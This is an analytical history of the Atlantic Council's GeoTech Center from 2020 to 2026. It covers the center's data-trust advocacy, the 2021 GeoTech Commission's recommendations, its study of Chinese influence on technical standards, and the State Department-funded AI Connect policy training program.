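# The Atlantic Council GeoTech Center and its work on AI and data, 2020–2026

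## Founding and early work on data, 2020–2021

The GeoTech Center is a unit of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Since March 2020 it has worked on the geopolitics of data, artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. It has convened two commissions, which reported in May 2021 and June 2026, and has trained officials in other countries in AI policy with money from the US State Department.

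The center's parent, the Atlantic Council, dates from 1961, runs on donations and describes its work as "publishing research and convening communities of influence". A center inside a think tank does the same on a narrower subject, publishing papers, holding events and briefing officials and legislators. It cannot pass a law, write a regulation or spend public money, so any effect it has must come through people who can. That makes the effect hard to trace, and much of what is on record about the center's influence comes from the Council itself.

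### The launch

According to the Atlantic Council, planning began in the middle of 2019, alongside a Rockefeller Foundation grant for work on China's data and AI efforts. David Bray, the founding director, agreed to build the center in December of that year, according to his Atlantic Council biography. The Atlantic Council announced the center to the press on 11 March 2020, with the mission of ensuring "technology for good" among individuals, societies and the international community. The center began with a staff of one and a very wide brief: data and machine learning, personalized medicine, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), nanotechnology, green energy, commercial space, robotics, synthetic biology and other technologies "on the horizon".

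The center brought in outside fellows to supply the missing expertise. The first group included Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister of Australia; Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton; and Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords who co-chaired the British parliament's cross-party group on AI. In *Welcoming our GeoTech Fellows*, Bray (2020) gave each fellow a subject, such as geopolitics for Turnbull and the ethics of AI for Clement-Jones, and openly said that fellows also brought "access" to governments, companies and universities.

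Bray had spent much of his career on technology in emergencies. From 2000 to 2005 he worked on bioterrorism preparedness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where he led the technology side of the response to the 2001 anthrax attacks and to SARS in 2003. He later went to Afghanistan for the Defense Department, directed a national commission on the intelligence agencies' research programs, and ran information technology at the Federal Communications Commission. He came to the Council from the People-Centered Internet coalition and was the center's founding director until 2021, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *David A. Bray*. The Atlantic Council's *Reaching consensus on the future of data* summarizes a talk he gave before the center was founded. In it, he argued that people should own the data about themselves, and that open societies would otherwise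 drift into surveillance states or into "surveillance capitalism", an economy built on tracking what people do.

At the launch event, Bray conceded that Western countries had long failed to work out what they meant by "Tech for Good", the center's central phrase. He said the first job was to settle the definitions and "how do we measure it", because the answer would set the road map for ten years. He hoped a shared definition might open the way to work with "nontraditional partners", including other countries. *Setting a roadmap to achieve "Tech for Good"* (Wemer, 2020) also reports the speech of Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and honorary co-chair of the center's first commission, who said the United States was in a race with China over AI, quantum computing and 5G and had to win it. The two aims can coexist, but progress would be measured differently, by an American lead in fields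 such as quantum computing for McCaul's aim and by improvements in people's lives for Bray's.

### How the center expected to have an effect

The center calls itself a "bridge" between technologists and policymakers. The mission statement on the Atlantic Council website, read together with the launch documents, implies a four-step process. First, the center brings together people who understand a technology and people who make decisions about it. They identify uses that would benefit the public, and the social and geopolitical risks of those uses. Staff and fellows then develop policy options from these discussions and present them in a paper or briefing. Finally, a government, legislature or company adopts an option, which leads to some improvement.

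The center controls the first three steps and can measure them by counting events, reports and meetings. The fourth depends on others. The center succeeds only if an official adopts a recommendation that they probably would not have adopted otherwise, and the policy then has the intended result. Judging the result requires knowing in advance which results count as good. In the launch announcement, Bray promised that the center and its commission would "help define what measurable good outcomes include".

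The center's annual reports do not contain such a definition. The Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Center* (2021), which covers 2020, lists activities, including more than fifty events, staff growth from one to eleven, a new weekly web program and several series of discussions. The report on the following year, also titled Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Center*, counts more than forty-eight virtual events and restates "technology for good" in terms of values such as inclusion, equity and trust between stakeholders, but gives no indicator for any of them. The center still expressed the ambition in October 2026, when its commentary page, the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues & Analyses*, described an evaluation of "measurable policy solutions."

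### A first year online

The center opened on the day the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. It launched online, with Atlantic Council panels on work, data, supply chains and trust, and held nearly all its later 2020 events online too. Bray's background was relevant to the pandemic. The center's Atlantic Council listings for April include discussions on using data against the virus, mismatches in the buying of medical equipment, data trusts and standards for a return to work.

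According to the Atlantic Council's *Event recap* (2020), speakers at a GeoTech Center panel on 20 April agreed that contact tracing, symptom tracking and certificates of immunity would lead the way out of lockdown. They also saw that little of what these measures required was in place, since good local data were scarce and scattered and countries had not decided which foreign immunity certificates to accept. People would have to share information about their health, and several panelists thought the public had reason to hesitate, given how governments had used emergency powers such as the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks.

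In April 2020, the center also sent a questionnaire to more than 100 technology specialists for *Expert survey series* (Scott, 2020). Most expected the pandemic to speed up innovation significantly in work, data and AI, supply chains, and medicine, but to have little effect on commercial space. Scott, who wrote up much of the center's work that year, was wary of this optimism because respondents rarely expected the virus to hold innovation back, although it was already using up money and staff that might have gone into research.

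A later survey, on supply chains, drew 45 respondents. Limbago and Scott (2020), in *Expert survey series*, found that slightly more than half had experienced little or no disruption, and 44 percent named poor planning for near-term disruptions as the top weakness in their supply chains. More than half expected to have fewer suppliers in China, and three quarters expected more in the United States. The respondents were all volunteers, and 44 percent of them is only about twenty people, so the figures are better read as a rough indication of business opinion in mid-2020 than as a forecast.

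The center's boldest claim for the year, made in its annual report, was that in March 2020 it produced the "first ever analysis" to indicate that food supply chains could become a major problem. The report also says the center helped the World Health Organization on data governance. The center passed the food analysis to the United Nations World Food Programme, which, the report adds, went on to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize is not evidence that anyone used the analysis, and the report does not mention any decision that the World Food Programme made because of it.

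### The Data Salons

Health data raised the general problem of what terms should govern the collection of information about people. The center took this up in the Data Salons, a series of six roundtables it ran in 2020 with the consulting firm Accenture, a founding partner of the center. The roundtables usually consisted of a recorded public talk followed by a private discussion, and participants could not attribute remarks from the discussion to each other.

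At the first salon, on 27 May 2020, the speakers were Jennifer King, director of consumer privacy at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, and Jana Gooth, legal adviser to a member of the European Parliament. Their subject was "notice and consent", the system in which a company publishes its terms and the user clicks to accept. As Scott (2020), in *Event recap*, relates, King argued that the system fails on its own terms. There are far too many agreements, updated too often, for anyone to read, so a click conveys no informed choice and mainly protects the company from liability. She wanted a new framework instead of repairs to the old one, and went through several candidates:

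- software agents that would manage a person's privacy settings everywhere, much as a password manager handles passwords;
- rules for public spaces, where a passer-by has no chance to refuse a camera;
- data trusts, which would move control over data from the individual to a community;
- an independent body to measure the harm that particular uses of data cause.

Gooth replied that Europe had the same problem because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still relied on notice and consent and did not address design. As reported, her claim about design goes too far, since Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default". But her broader point holds, because Europeans still ordinarily encountered privacy law through consent screens. Participants in the discussion repeatedly raised the shortage of skilled people to enforce even the existing rules.

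The second salon, on 17 June, was about whether better technology could protect privacy when a crisis demands more knowledge. Davi Ottenheimer, vice president of trust and digital ethics at the software company Inrupt, described a trade-off in which losing some privacy means gaining some knowledge, and vice versa, though the people who lose the privacy are often not those who gain the knowledge. According to a second *Event recap* by Scott (2020), Ottenheimer proposed two conditions for emergency access to data. Users must have an off switch to end the extra access when they choose. There must also be a reset to return to the earlier state of information, correct what was false and undo the loss of privacy.

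Several participants objected that this made an ethical problem look like an engineering one. They preferred legal duties of care for companies that hold data, enforced by incentives or penalties. Their doubt seems justified at least for the reset, because software can close off access to a record but cannot make a health agency or an employer forget what it has already learned. In Scott's account, the two camps eventually moved closer, toward the view that most workable schemes would need both technical and legal parts. Later salons covered GeoTech themes such as digital identity and Indigenous peoples' control over their own data.

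### Data trusts

The idea that came up most often at these events was the data trust, in which a steward manages data under agreed rules on behalf of the people or organizations it comes from. Hall and Clement-Jones had made the case for it in April 2020 at the Atlantic Council event *Why data trusts could help us better respond and rebuild from COVID-19* (2020). Bray saw data trusts as the way to put into practice a slogan he often repeated, that companies and countries must learn to do data "with people, not to people".

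Bray (2020) gave the fullest example in *We can increase public participation in data and avoid surveillance states*, which proposed a trust for a single region to help its workers return to their jobs. Public and private institutions there would agree by contract to share data on when a building was last cleaned, whether a workplace had effective safety rules, and which bus and train lines were running. The contracts would set the permitted uses, the ethical standards, and separate modes for normal operation and emergencies, when institutions would have to open more of their data. Algorithms could learn from the pooled data, but personal and proprietary data would be protected, and deleted after a certain point. Outside auditors would check whether users followed the rules and whether the data were helping the region recover.

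A data trust differs from an ordinary database in the legal duty of the people who run it. Zarkadakis (2020) explained in *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation* that trustees would have a fiduciary duty, meaning they would be legally required to put the interests of data providers ahead of those of data users. A company that wanted information would contract with the trust for access instead of collecting the data itself. The providers could elect the trustees, audit them and vote on the rules.

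The main difficulty is that the trustees are another body that people have to trust, and an expensive one. *Digital crossroads* (Prado, 2020) reports on a center panel of 12 August 2020 that discussed this at some length. Michael Ingrassia, president of the data company Truata, pointed out that data are "both an asset and a contingent liability", because the more a trust holds, the more it must spend on protecting it. Control over the data is also a problem, since long-running medical studies may lose subjects halfway through if people can withdraw their data, but if they cannot, it is unclear in what sense the data are still theirs. The April panel had already failed to agree on who should be in charge because its members doubted the competence of governments, the accountability of companies and the effectiveness of the United Nations.

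The August panel proposed starting small, with a first pilot run by a non-profit. The data would stay decentralized, with keys only for those "we really trust", so that no single store would be worth stealing or abusing. This plan deals reasonably well with misuse, but it does little about withdrawal and leaves open who pays. Zarkadakis suggested that trusts could sell access and return the proceeds to the providers as dividends, perhaps even enough to help fund a basic income. He cited American Airlines, whose loyalty program had served as collateral for a $4.7 billion government loan. But an airline's loyalty program also earns money by selling miles to banks, so its value is a poor guide to what the data alone would sell for. A trust that depends on selling access would also have a standing reason to approve sales, which is the conflict of interest that the fiduciary duty is meant to prevent.

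Zarkadakis's other example was Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, had planned a district full of sensors and then withdrawn in May 2020. He suggested that a trust run by citizens' representatives might have saved the project. He did not mention that the company's own plan of June 2019 had included a "civic data trust" to govern the district's data, as the Centre for Free Expression's *"Urban Data" & "Civic Data Trusts" in the Smart City* (2019) describes. In negotiations later that year, The Logic reported, the company gave up the independent trust and let a government body take over the task. When it withdrew, it said that economic uncertainty had made the project too hard to finance, according to BNN Bloomberg. This does not refute Zarkadakis, who wanted a trust that citizens would run democratically, but it does suggest that people find a "data trust" reassuring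 only if they already accept whoever is setting it up.

Specialists elsewhere had made no more progress. *Data trusts*, a working paper from the Data Trusts Initiative that followed a November 2020 workshop, still found gaps in the understanding of what form such trusts should take and what they should do. Bray's regional plan was the closest the center came in its first year to a measurable good outcome, because it included an audit of results. The center's annual reports for 2020 and 2021 do not mention any region that adopted the plan.

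## The first GeoTech Commission and competition with China, 2020–2023

The center's main project in its first fourteen months was a commission on technology policy, which the Atlantic Council announced the day it launched the center. In March 2020 the Council planned to publish the commission's report around that November's elections, but the report came out on 26 May 2021, four months into a new administration.

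### The members

Four members of Congress were honorary co-chairs, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber. When the report appeared, Senator Mark Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee and Senator Rob Portman was the senior Republican on Homeland Security. The House members were Suzan DelBene, a former Microsoft executive, and Michael McCaul, who led the Republicans on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The working co-chairs were John Goodman, head of Accenture Federal Services, and Teresa Carlson, who had built up Amazon's cloud business with governments before moving to the software company Splunk. Bray was executive director.

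The Atlantic Council (2021) named fourteen other commissioners in its press release. Seven worked for companies, including Amazon Web Services, Accenture and Google. Four were best known as former officials, such as Michael Chertoff, who had been secretary of homeland security. Two came from universities and one from the Rockefeller Foundation. None represented a consumer group or a trade union, although the commission made recommendations on privacy and the future of work. Accenture and Amazon, which paid for the commission, also sell technology to the federal agencies it was advising.

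The group continued after publishing its report. An Atlantic Council membership list from 2023 or later shows Max Peterson of Amazon Web Services as co-chair in place of Carlson.

### The GeoTech Decade

The commission's central idea was that 2021–2031 would be the "GeoTech Decade", in which technology and data would have an outsized effect on world politics. The Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) places it after a decade of counterterrorism (2001–2011) and a decade of falling trust in governments and big technology companies (2011–2021).

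The commissioners expected a shift in power for two main reasons. Scientific knowledge had spread around the world, which weakened the advantage the United States had long drawn from better technology. Between 2000 and 2017, spending on research and development grew by 4.3 percent a year in the United States and 17.3 percent a year in China. Networks and supply chains had also become so interconnected that a problem in one place could quickly spread to many others. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, for example, hackers hid malicious code in a trusted update that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded.

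The commission believed that governments could not keep pace with any of this. Among other gaps, it said that the US strategy for critical and emerging technologies had no implementation plan, that the country had no general privacy law, and that agencies and companies shared too little information about cyberattacks.

The commission's forecast that technology would matter more in world politics has held up well so far. An article attached to *Testimony of Dr. David Bray* (Bray, 2025) describes how the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, after which China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. But the forecast was a safe one in May 2021, when Washington had already spent years trying to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of other countries' 5G networks. The commission also did not say how to measure an "outsized" effect,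 so it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong by 2031.

The division into three decades is a framing device, and its dates fit the evidence poorly. In Pew Research Center surveys, most of the fall in Americans' trust in their government after 2001 came before 2011, during the supposed decade of counterterrorism.

### What the commission recommended

The commission made 38 numbered recommendations, plus a chapter on work, in seven areas:

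- global leadership in science and technology;
- secure data and communications, including quantum technology;
- trust and confidence in the digital economy;
- supply chains and the resilience of critical systems;
- global health protection;
- space operations;
- the future of work.

The commission's first recommendation was a national technology strategy, with long-term goals set by the administration and annual reviews by Congress. The goal for AI was to develop algorithms that people could test, adjust and trust, and that needed far less data, power and time. The commission also proposed a "Global GeoTech Alliance and Executive Council" made up of US officials and companies. For cooperation with allies, it separately recommended a new body in which democracies would coordinate their technology policies and standards. The administration would also review each year how other countries used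 technology against their citizens' rights, and choose its partners accordingly.

Most of the proposals on AI, data, privacy and trust are in the third chapter of the Atlantic Council report. Many of them rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or on the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

| Who would act | What they would do | By what means |
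|---|---|---|
| Congress | Create a national data privacy standard | A law overriding inconsistent state laws |
| Administration, through NIST | Develop technologies that protect privacy while data are in use | Full-scale tests against US law and the EU's GDPR |
| Administration, through NIST | Measure how far users trust the digital economy | New methods and a coalition to write international standards |
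| Congress | Audit whether measures to ensure trust work | A new or existing body, such as the Government Accountability Office |
| Congress, through the National Academies | Review standards for trustworthy digital infrastructure | A commissioned study |
| Congress, through the National Science Foundation | Teach people to judge information online | Grants to a group of universities |
| Congress, through a national laboratory or new research center | Try out AI in public services | Funded projects in health care, job training and food distribution |
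| Administration, through the National Academies | Assess the ethical and social issues in particular uses of AI | A framework identifying where new federal rules are needed |

Five of these eight proposals amount to studies, tests, measurements or demonstrations. Only the privacy standard would directly impose new duties on companies. For AI, the commission wanted pilot projects and an ethical framework before rules.

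### From problem to proposal: the privacy standard

The privacy standard was a response to a patchwork of laws. State legislators had proposed more than 150 data privacy laws in 2019 alone, and there was no general federal law. Machine learning also made privacy harder to protect because it could reveal private details by combining data sets that looked harmless on their own.

The commission considered two models for a federal law. Under the GDPR, as the commissioners understood it, a company complies by showing that it followed the prescribed procedures. Under an "outcome-based" law, a company must achieve a certain level of protection but can choose how. The outcome-based model suits technology that changes quickly, but the GDPR model was more widely followed abroad, so adopting it would make US rules easier to align with those of other countries. The commission did not fully choose between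 them, but it listed what the law should contain.

A company that makes a sleep-tracking app, for instance, would have to tell users what it collects and why, and get their express consent first. Users could later withdraw consent and have their data deleted or moved elsewhere. The company could not use the data to discriminate against legally protected groups. It would have to report publicly on the data it held and undergo an independent audit every year. Federal and state authorities would enforce the law, with stricter treatment for more sensitive data.

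Consent is the weakest part. At the center's first Data Salon, Jennifer King had argued that people face far too many agreements to read, and clearer notices would not reduce the number. Audits are more promising because they do not depend on the user's attention, but private auditors can miss a great deal. The commission cited the auditors who approved Facebook's privacy practices after the Cambridge Analytica leak, and it wanted regulators to do checks too.

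Privacy bills in Congress have repeatedly stalled over whether federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The commission wanted federal law to override "inconsistent" state laws but did not say whether a stricter law would count as inconsistent, and it did not propose a right to sue. Congress still had not passed a general privacy law when Bray testified in September 2025.

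### China and technical standards

At the launch event, Warner said that Chinese technology companies too often worked with the Communist Party to build a surveillance state, and that democracies should set the standards for new technologies together (Golden 2021, *New technologies will reshape the world in the next decade*). In October 2021 the center published *Standardizing the future*, a study of how much influence China had over such standards. Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) worked on it with the American Edge Project, a coalition promoting American technology companies. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Facebook had helped to set up the coalition.

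A technical standard is a shared specification, like the rules that let any browser open any web page. In an international standards body, engineers, companies and national delegates draft a specification, negotiate until they broadly agree, and then approve it. Adoption is voluntary, but companies usually adopt a standard so their products will work with everyone else's. A company whose patented technology becomes part of the standard can collect license fees, and later inventions may build on it. Voting rules vary. The International Organization for Standardization admits only national standards bodies and gives each one vote, while 15 of the 39 bodies in the study tie members' rights to how much they pay.

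China joined this system only in the late 1990s. Its government's fifteen-year plan, China Standards 2035, aims for more Chinese-owned international standards and more Chinese representatives in leading positions. Neaher and colleagues counted the votes in the 39 bodies as of July 2021, assigning each company to the country of its headquarters. The United States had at least half the votes in eleven bodies, and none of the other eight countries they examined had half in any. China had more votes than the United States in only two. One was 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, where China had 19 percent of the votes and the United States had 13 percent. At the UN's telecommunications agency, China also had 28 percent of the rapporteurs, who lead the work on individual questions within study groups, while the United States had 4 percent.

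The researchers concluded that there was, for the time being, "no cause for concern" about unfair Chinese influence. The figures show that China was far from dominating the system in 2021, but not whether its share was growing, which the researchers left open. Giving all 39 bodies equal weight also plays down telecommunications, where China was strongest and American officials were already worried about Huawei. Votes also do not show who is directing the voters, and law-enforcement specialists told the team they were concerned that seemingly independent companies might be acting for the Chinese government.

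Neaher and colleagues argued that packing committees would fail in any case, because the best-engineered standards tend to win. Their main example was color television. France adopted its own system, SECAM, in 1967 and urged its former colonies to do the same, but most European countries chose West Germany's PAL, which was easier to edit. However, another of their examples suggests that an early lead can keep a standard in use despite better designs. The QWERTY keyboard has survived since 1874 largely because replacing it would cost so much. China has a better chance of gaining such a lead than France had, because its home market is far larger.

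Others have been more worried. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China pays companies to propose standards and coerces Chinese firms into voting as a bloc. According to the Council on Competitiveness' *Win the global technology competition*, Chinese companies also work outside the committees by establishing their preferred standards in countries that host projects under the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, and 49 countries have signed agreements on mutual recognition. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think many of the concerns are legitimate and the market-led American approach is too weak.

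Neaher and colleagues advised the United States to compete on engineering. They wanted more investment in American technology, money for open-source standards, and a federal office to work with companies on standards policy. They also recommended putting more effort into sustained participation rather than sending more delegates. One would expect the technology industry to want public investment with few new obligations, but most of the experts they interviewed favored it too.

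### The costs of a technology race

The commission had wanted the United States and its allies to remain preeminent. In December 2021 the center published *Unpacking the Geopolitics of Technology*, a paper written with Finland's foreign ministry. In it, Burrows, Mueller-Kaler and colleagues (2021) warned that rivalry could split the world economy into separate technological blocs and lower growth for everyone.

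They also doubted that sanctions would deter China. Chinese companies had preferred American chips because the chips were better. Once Washington began cutting off supplies, those companies had a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers and help them improve, as many in the Chinese leadership had long wanted. Most American chipmakers made at least a quarter of their sales in China and stood to lose part of that market. Later events support the doubt about deterrence. Washington tightened its controls sharply from 2022, but Chinese companies kept developing chips and released AI models close to the best American ones, though they might have advanced faster without the controls.

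The paper's other main argument, about domestic politics, was that automation destroys jobs in some places while growth concentrates in large cities, and that people who feel they have lost out turn to populists. As evidence, Burrows and colleagues noted that the counties Joe Biden won in 2020 produced 71 percent of US economic output, but that figure does not show that automation caused the divide. They also overstated a well-known 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, describing it as a high probability that 47 percent of workers would see their jobs automated within two decades.

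The paper ends with three scenarios, rather than predictions, for the following five to ten years. In one, companies automate so fast after the pandemic that full employment never returns. But actual US unemployment was back to its pre-pandemic level by mid-2022. In another, the US government revives Cold War-style joint export controls and presses reluctant Europeans to take part. This came closer to what happened, as the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines. The third, about a fragmented internet and failed attempts at global regulation, is too broad to check in the same way.

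### Reception and influence

According to the Atlantic Council, President Biden and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, received hand-delivered copies of the commission's report, and the standards paper "led to a briefing" with the Commerce Department. These claims concern access and don't show whether anyone changed a decision. The Council also cites strong endorsements of the report from Warner, Portman, DelBene and McCaul, but all four were honorary co-chairs of the commission.

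Some later laws match the commission's recommendations. The commission called for investment in a secure supply of chips, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for the industry. But Warner and McCaul had helped introduce the bills behind that funding in June 2020, almost a year before the report. Congress had also enacted Portman's proposal for a national AI initiative months before the commission reported. The recommended privacy standard closely resembles an earlier DelBene bill that combined express consent, independent audits and priority over state law. The commission cited Portman's and DelBene's bills, as well as one of Warner's on technology partnerships among democracies, so it seems to have taken these ideas from Congress. Its backing may have helped the proposals advance, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that.

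The case of standards is similar. The White House published a national standards strategy in May 2023, nineteen months after the center's paper. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the briefing could have fed into the strategy, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. Implementation has since stalled, according to CSIS's *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy*.

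There is better evidence that people outside the Council noticed the work. In *Standardizing the Future*, Labucay (2022) reviewed the standards paper for the German journal *SIRIUS*. According to the Embassy of Finland's *Finland and Atlantic Council convene experts to chart a safe course*, close to 100 people from government, universities and the media attended the launch of the December paper, where the White House adviser Anne Neuberger gave the keynote.

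In the conclusion to its report, the commission compared its aims with those of Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report to the president called for a national research foundation. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later. But Bush ran the government's wartime research office and wrote his report in answer to questions from President Roosevelt, while the GeoTech Commission was a private body and no official had to respond to it.

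The report entered the congressional record in September 2025, when Bray, by then at the Stimson Center, testified before a House subcommittee that covers AI. He attached it as the eighth of eleven additional items but did not discuss it in his statement. Because Bray had directed the commission himself, his citation is little evidence of what legislators thought of the report. The commission had wanted a single national privacy standard, but Bray now recommended a "light-touch" approach that would update existing laws field by field, including the Privacy Act of 1974 and the health privacy law HIPAA.

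## AI training abroad, new directors and a merger of programs, 2022–2025

After the commission reported, the center's main new project was AI Connect, a program to train people in low- and middle-income countries in AI policy. The US State Department paid for it through a $1.3 million cooperative agreement, a federal award in which the funding agency takes a substantial part in the work. In its annual report on 2021, the Atlantic Council called this one of the largest grants the State Department had ever awarded, which can hardly be true because the department makes many far larger awards. It was still a lot of money for the center. Bold.pro's *Dr. David Bray*, the founding director's online résumé, puts the revenue of the center and its commission at $3 million by 2021.

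The résumé also credits Bray with winning the award. The Stimson Center says that Julian Mueller-Kaler, who co-wrote the GeoTech Center's December 2021 paper on the technology race, conceived and led the program.

### How AI Connect worked

The program took its principles from the nonbinding Recommendation on AI that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. Under these principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The center used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that meets these principles. The Recommendation also advises governments to fund research, build up digital infrastructure, prepare workers and cooperate across borders.

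Most of the participants' governments had no part in writing them. In its invitation to a first briefing in February 2022, the Atlantic Council said it wanted to help such countries take a fuller part in international discussions of AI policy. The State Department had a second aim, which the initiative's official title makes plain. The Potomac Officers Club's *Atlantic Council to Continue Work Under State Department's AI Connect II* gives that title as "Promoting American Leadership, Democratic Values, and Economic Prosperity in Artificial Intelligence". Many of these countries had not yet written any rules for AI, and Washington presumably hoped they would start from principles that the United States had already endorsed.

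Participants attended monthly webinars and regional workshops, and some received money to travel to conferences. Nashilongo Gervasius, a lecturer in digital communications at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, met other African specialists at the Nairobi workshop in spring 2023. The program then paid for her to attend a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva and another conference in San Francisco, where, according to the Atlantic Council, she discussed her region's concerns with American and international officials.

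The first cohort began on 31 March 2022 and had sixteen webinars and four workshops, in New Delhi, São Paulo, Prague and Nairobi. The second, AI Connect II, began on 27 March 2024 under a new agreement, with thirteen webinars planned and a workshop in Ho Chi Minh City that April.

### What participants learned

The early webinars followed the OECD Recommendation closely, with sessions on human-centered AI, research, digital infrastructure and preparing for changes in the labor market. Carl Frey spoke at the labor market session. A few months earlier, the center had overstated his estimate of jobs at risk. Later sessions covered AI in schools, health care, cities and farming, and then policy in each region, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect*.

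At the fourth webinar, on 30 June 2022, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divided AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system works safely in a wide range of real conditions. Assurance means that a system's operators can predict and understand what it does, and specification means getting it to do what they intend. A program that screens benefit claims, for example, might fail on handwritten forms, give no reasons an official could check, or learn to reject difficult claims because its designers had rewarded speed.

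Two speakers from the standards agency NIST then presented their draft AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to mapping, measuring and managing an AI system's risks. According to the Atlantic Council, Jen Gennai of Google described the company's internal checks, which included ethics consultants and spot tests. Her talk would have been useful to an official who wanted to know how a large developer works, but a company's account of its own safeguards doesn't show whether they work. The workshops were also slanted toward industry. Their site visits were to IBM in New Delhi, IBM and Microsoft in São Paulo, and Microsoft in Prague and Nairobi, so participants who came to learn how to govern AI spent part of their time with American companies that sell it.

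The second cohort started more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and generative AI had a larger place in the program. In July 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI, spoke about deepfakes in elections and about what she calls "soft-fakes", altered images or recordings that make a candidate more appealing. The Atlantic Council reports that she also described ways for the public to test AI systems, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and bias bounties, which reward outsiders for finding unfair treatment in an algorithm.

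The program also taught American policy. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar*, Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute gave the main talk on international governance in April 2024 and referred participants to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name that June. The OECD principles and the NIST framework have outlasted the order.

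A more basic objection is that the principles may not suit the countries in the program. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that supposedly universal terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered" carry assumptions from richer countries, and cites a 2021 poll in which people in lower-income countries distrusted AI the most. It was not writing about AI Connect, but the point applies. The organizers did include such criticism in the program. In May 2024 the Kenyan lawyer Lilian Olivia Orero told participants that developers in the Global North often train AI on data that do not reflect African conditions, which leaves marginalized people further behind. She asked for more local research and more attention to infrastructure and cultural practices, according to the Atlantic Council's summary of the session, also titled *AI Connect II webinar*. Her proposals would change how people carry out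 the principles but would not give African governments a say in what the principles are, which a training program could not have offered anyway.

### Three hundred policymakers

In May 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) reported that AI Connect had included 300 policymakers in more than 70 "global majority" countries, a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. The total counts everyone who had enrolled, and many of them were in the second cohort, which was only two months into a year-long course.

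Calling the participants "policymakers" is also generous, because some of them can influence policy but do not make it. *State Department, Atlantic Council Partner on AI Connect II Program* (Cooper 2024) describes a planned cohort of 150 from government, universities and industry. The two alumni who spoke at the second cohort's opening, Gervasius and Jibu Elias, were not policymakers. Elias ran a computing education program in India for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

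The second cohort opened with just over 100 members. If its final size was between 100 and 150, the first cohort had 150 to 200 members, and the original $1.3 million comes to roughly $6,500 to $8,700 per member of that first cohort. That does not seem excessive for a year of teaching with workshops on four continents, although only some members traveled.

It is unclear whether the training changed any policy. According to a report from the Ho Chi Minh City workshop by the Vietnamese chamber of commerce (VCCI, 2024), the center said it would help participants support their countries' AI strategies. But the Council's description of the program does not mention any strategy, law or regulation that a participant went on to shape. Such influence would be hard to establish in Vietnam, for example. Its science ministry co-hosted the workshop, which 44 participants from South and Southeast Asia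 attended, and later drafted the AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2025. A few days of discussion may have helped someone at the ministry, but showing that would require a provision in the law that a participant could trace back to the program, or at least a comparison with similar countries that sent nobody.

The alumni valued more modest benefits. Elias said the program had given him a global perspective and a chance to present what was happening in India. The organizers chose the two speakers for a launch event, so they are not a fair sample, but workshops and travel grants could plausibly lead to contacts of this kind.

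### After the aid cuts

AI Connect seems to have ended with its second cohort, but it is unclear whether the 2025 cuts to US foreign assistance contributed. The Council lists only eight of the thirteen planned webinars. The last one listed, on AI and the courts, took place on 6 November 2024, and President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025. A monthly schedule would have included a December session before the pause, so either the program was already slowing down or the Council had stopped updating the list.

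In February 2025 a Council spokesperson said the State Department had paused funding for a small number of projects about Chinese and Russian influence, and that "the vast majority of our work continues as planned". The statement appeared in *Anti-Trump Think Tanks Rake in Millions from Taxpayers for ‘Virtual Exchanges’* (2025), an article hostile to the funding in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. AI Connect does not obviously fit the description of the paused projects, but the cuts reached awards of its type. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Hit With Grant Breach Lawsuit in Claims Court* (2026) describes a suit by several organizations over terminated grants and cooperative agreements.

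The State Department had planned to continue this kind of training. Meridian's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* announces a three-year program for foreign officials and civil society groups, funded by the same State Department bureau, with the Council as a partner. The announcement is undated but refers to a strategy the department published in May 2024. There is no public information on how much of the program took place. The Atlantic Council's *Annual Report 2025/2026* reports 670 students in cybersecurity competitions and more than 1,200 people in digital-skills courses during 2025, but does not mention AI Connect.

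### Three heads in four years

The center changed leaders twice during this period. Bray stepped down in the second half of 2021, though the exact date is uncertain. The Atlantic Council's *GeoTech News Updates* still called him director on 29 July, and according to his résumé he became a distinguished fellow after the commission finished that year.

His successor, Lloyd Whitman, started in late June 2022. The center had been without a permanent head for at least six months, during which AI Connect began. When the Atlantic Council (2022) announced Whitman's appointment, it quoted Stephanie Wander, the center's director of programs, but did not name an interim director. Whitman was a physicist who had worked on science policy in the White House under Obama and Trump, and had held senior posts at NIST and the National Science Foundation.

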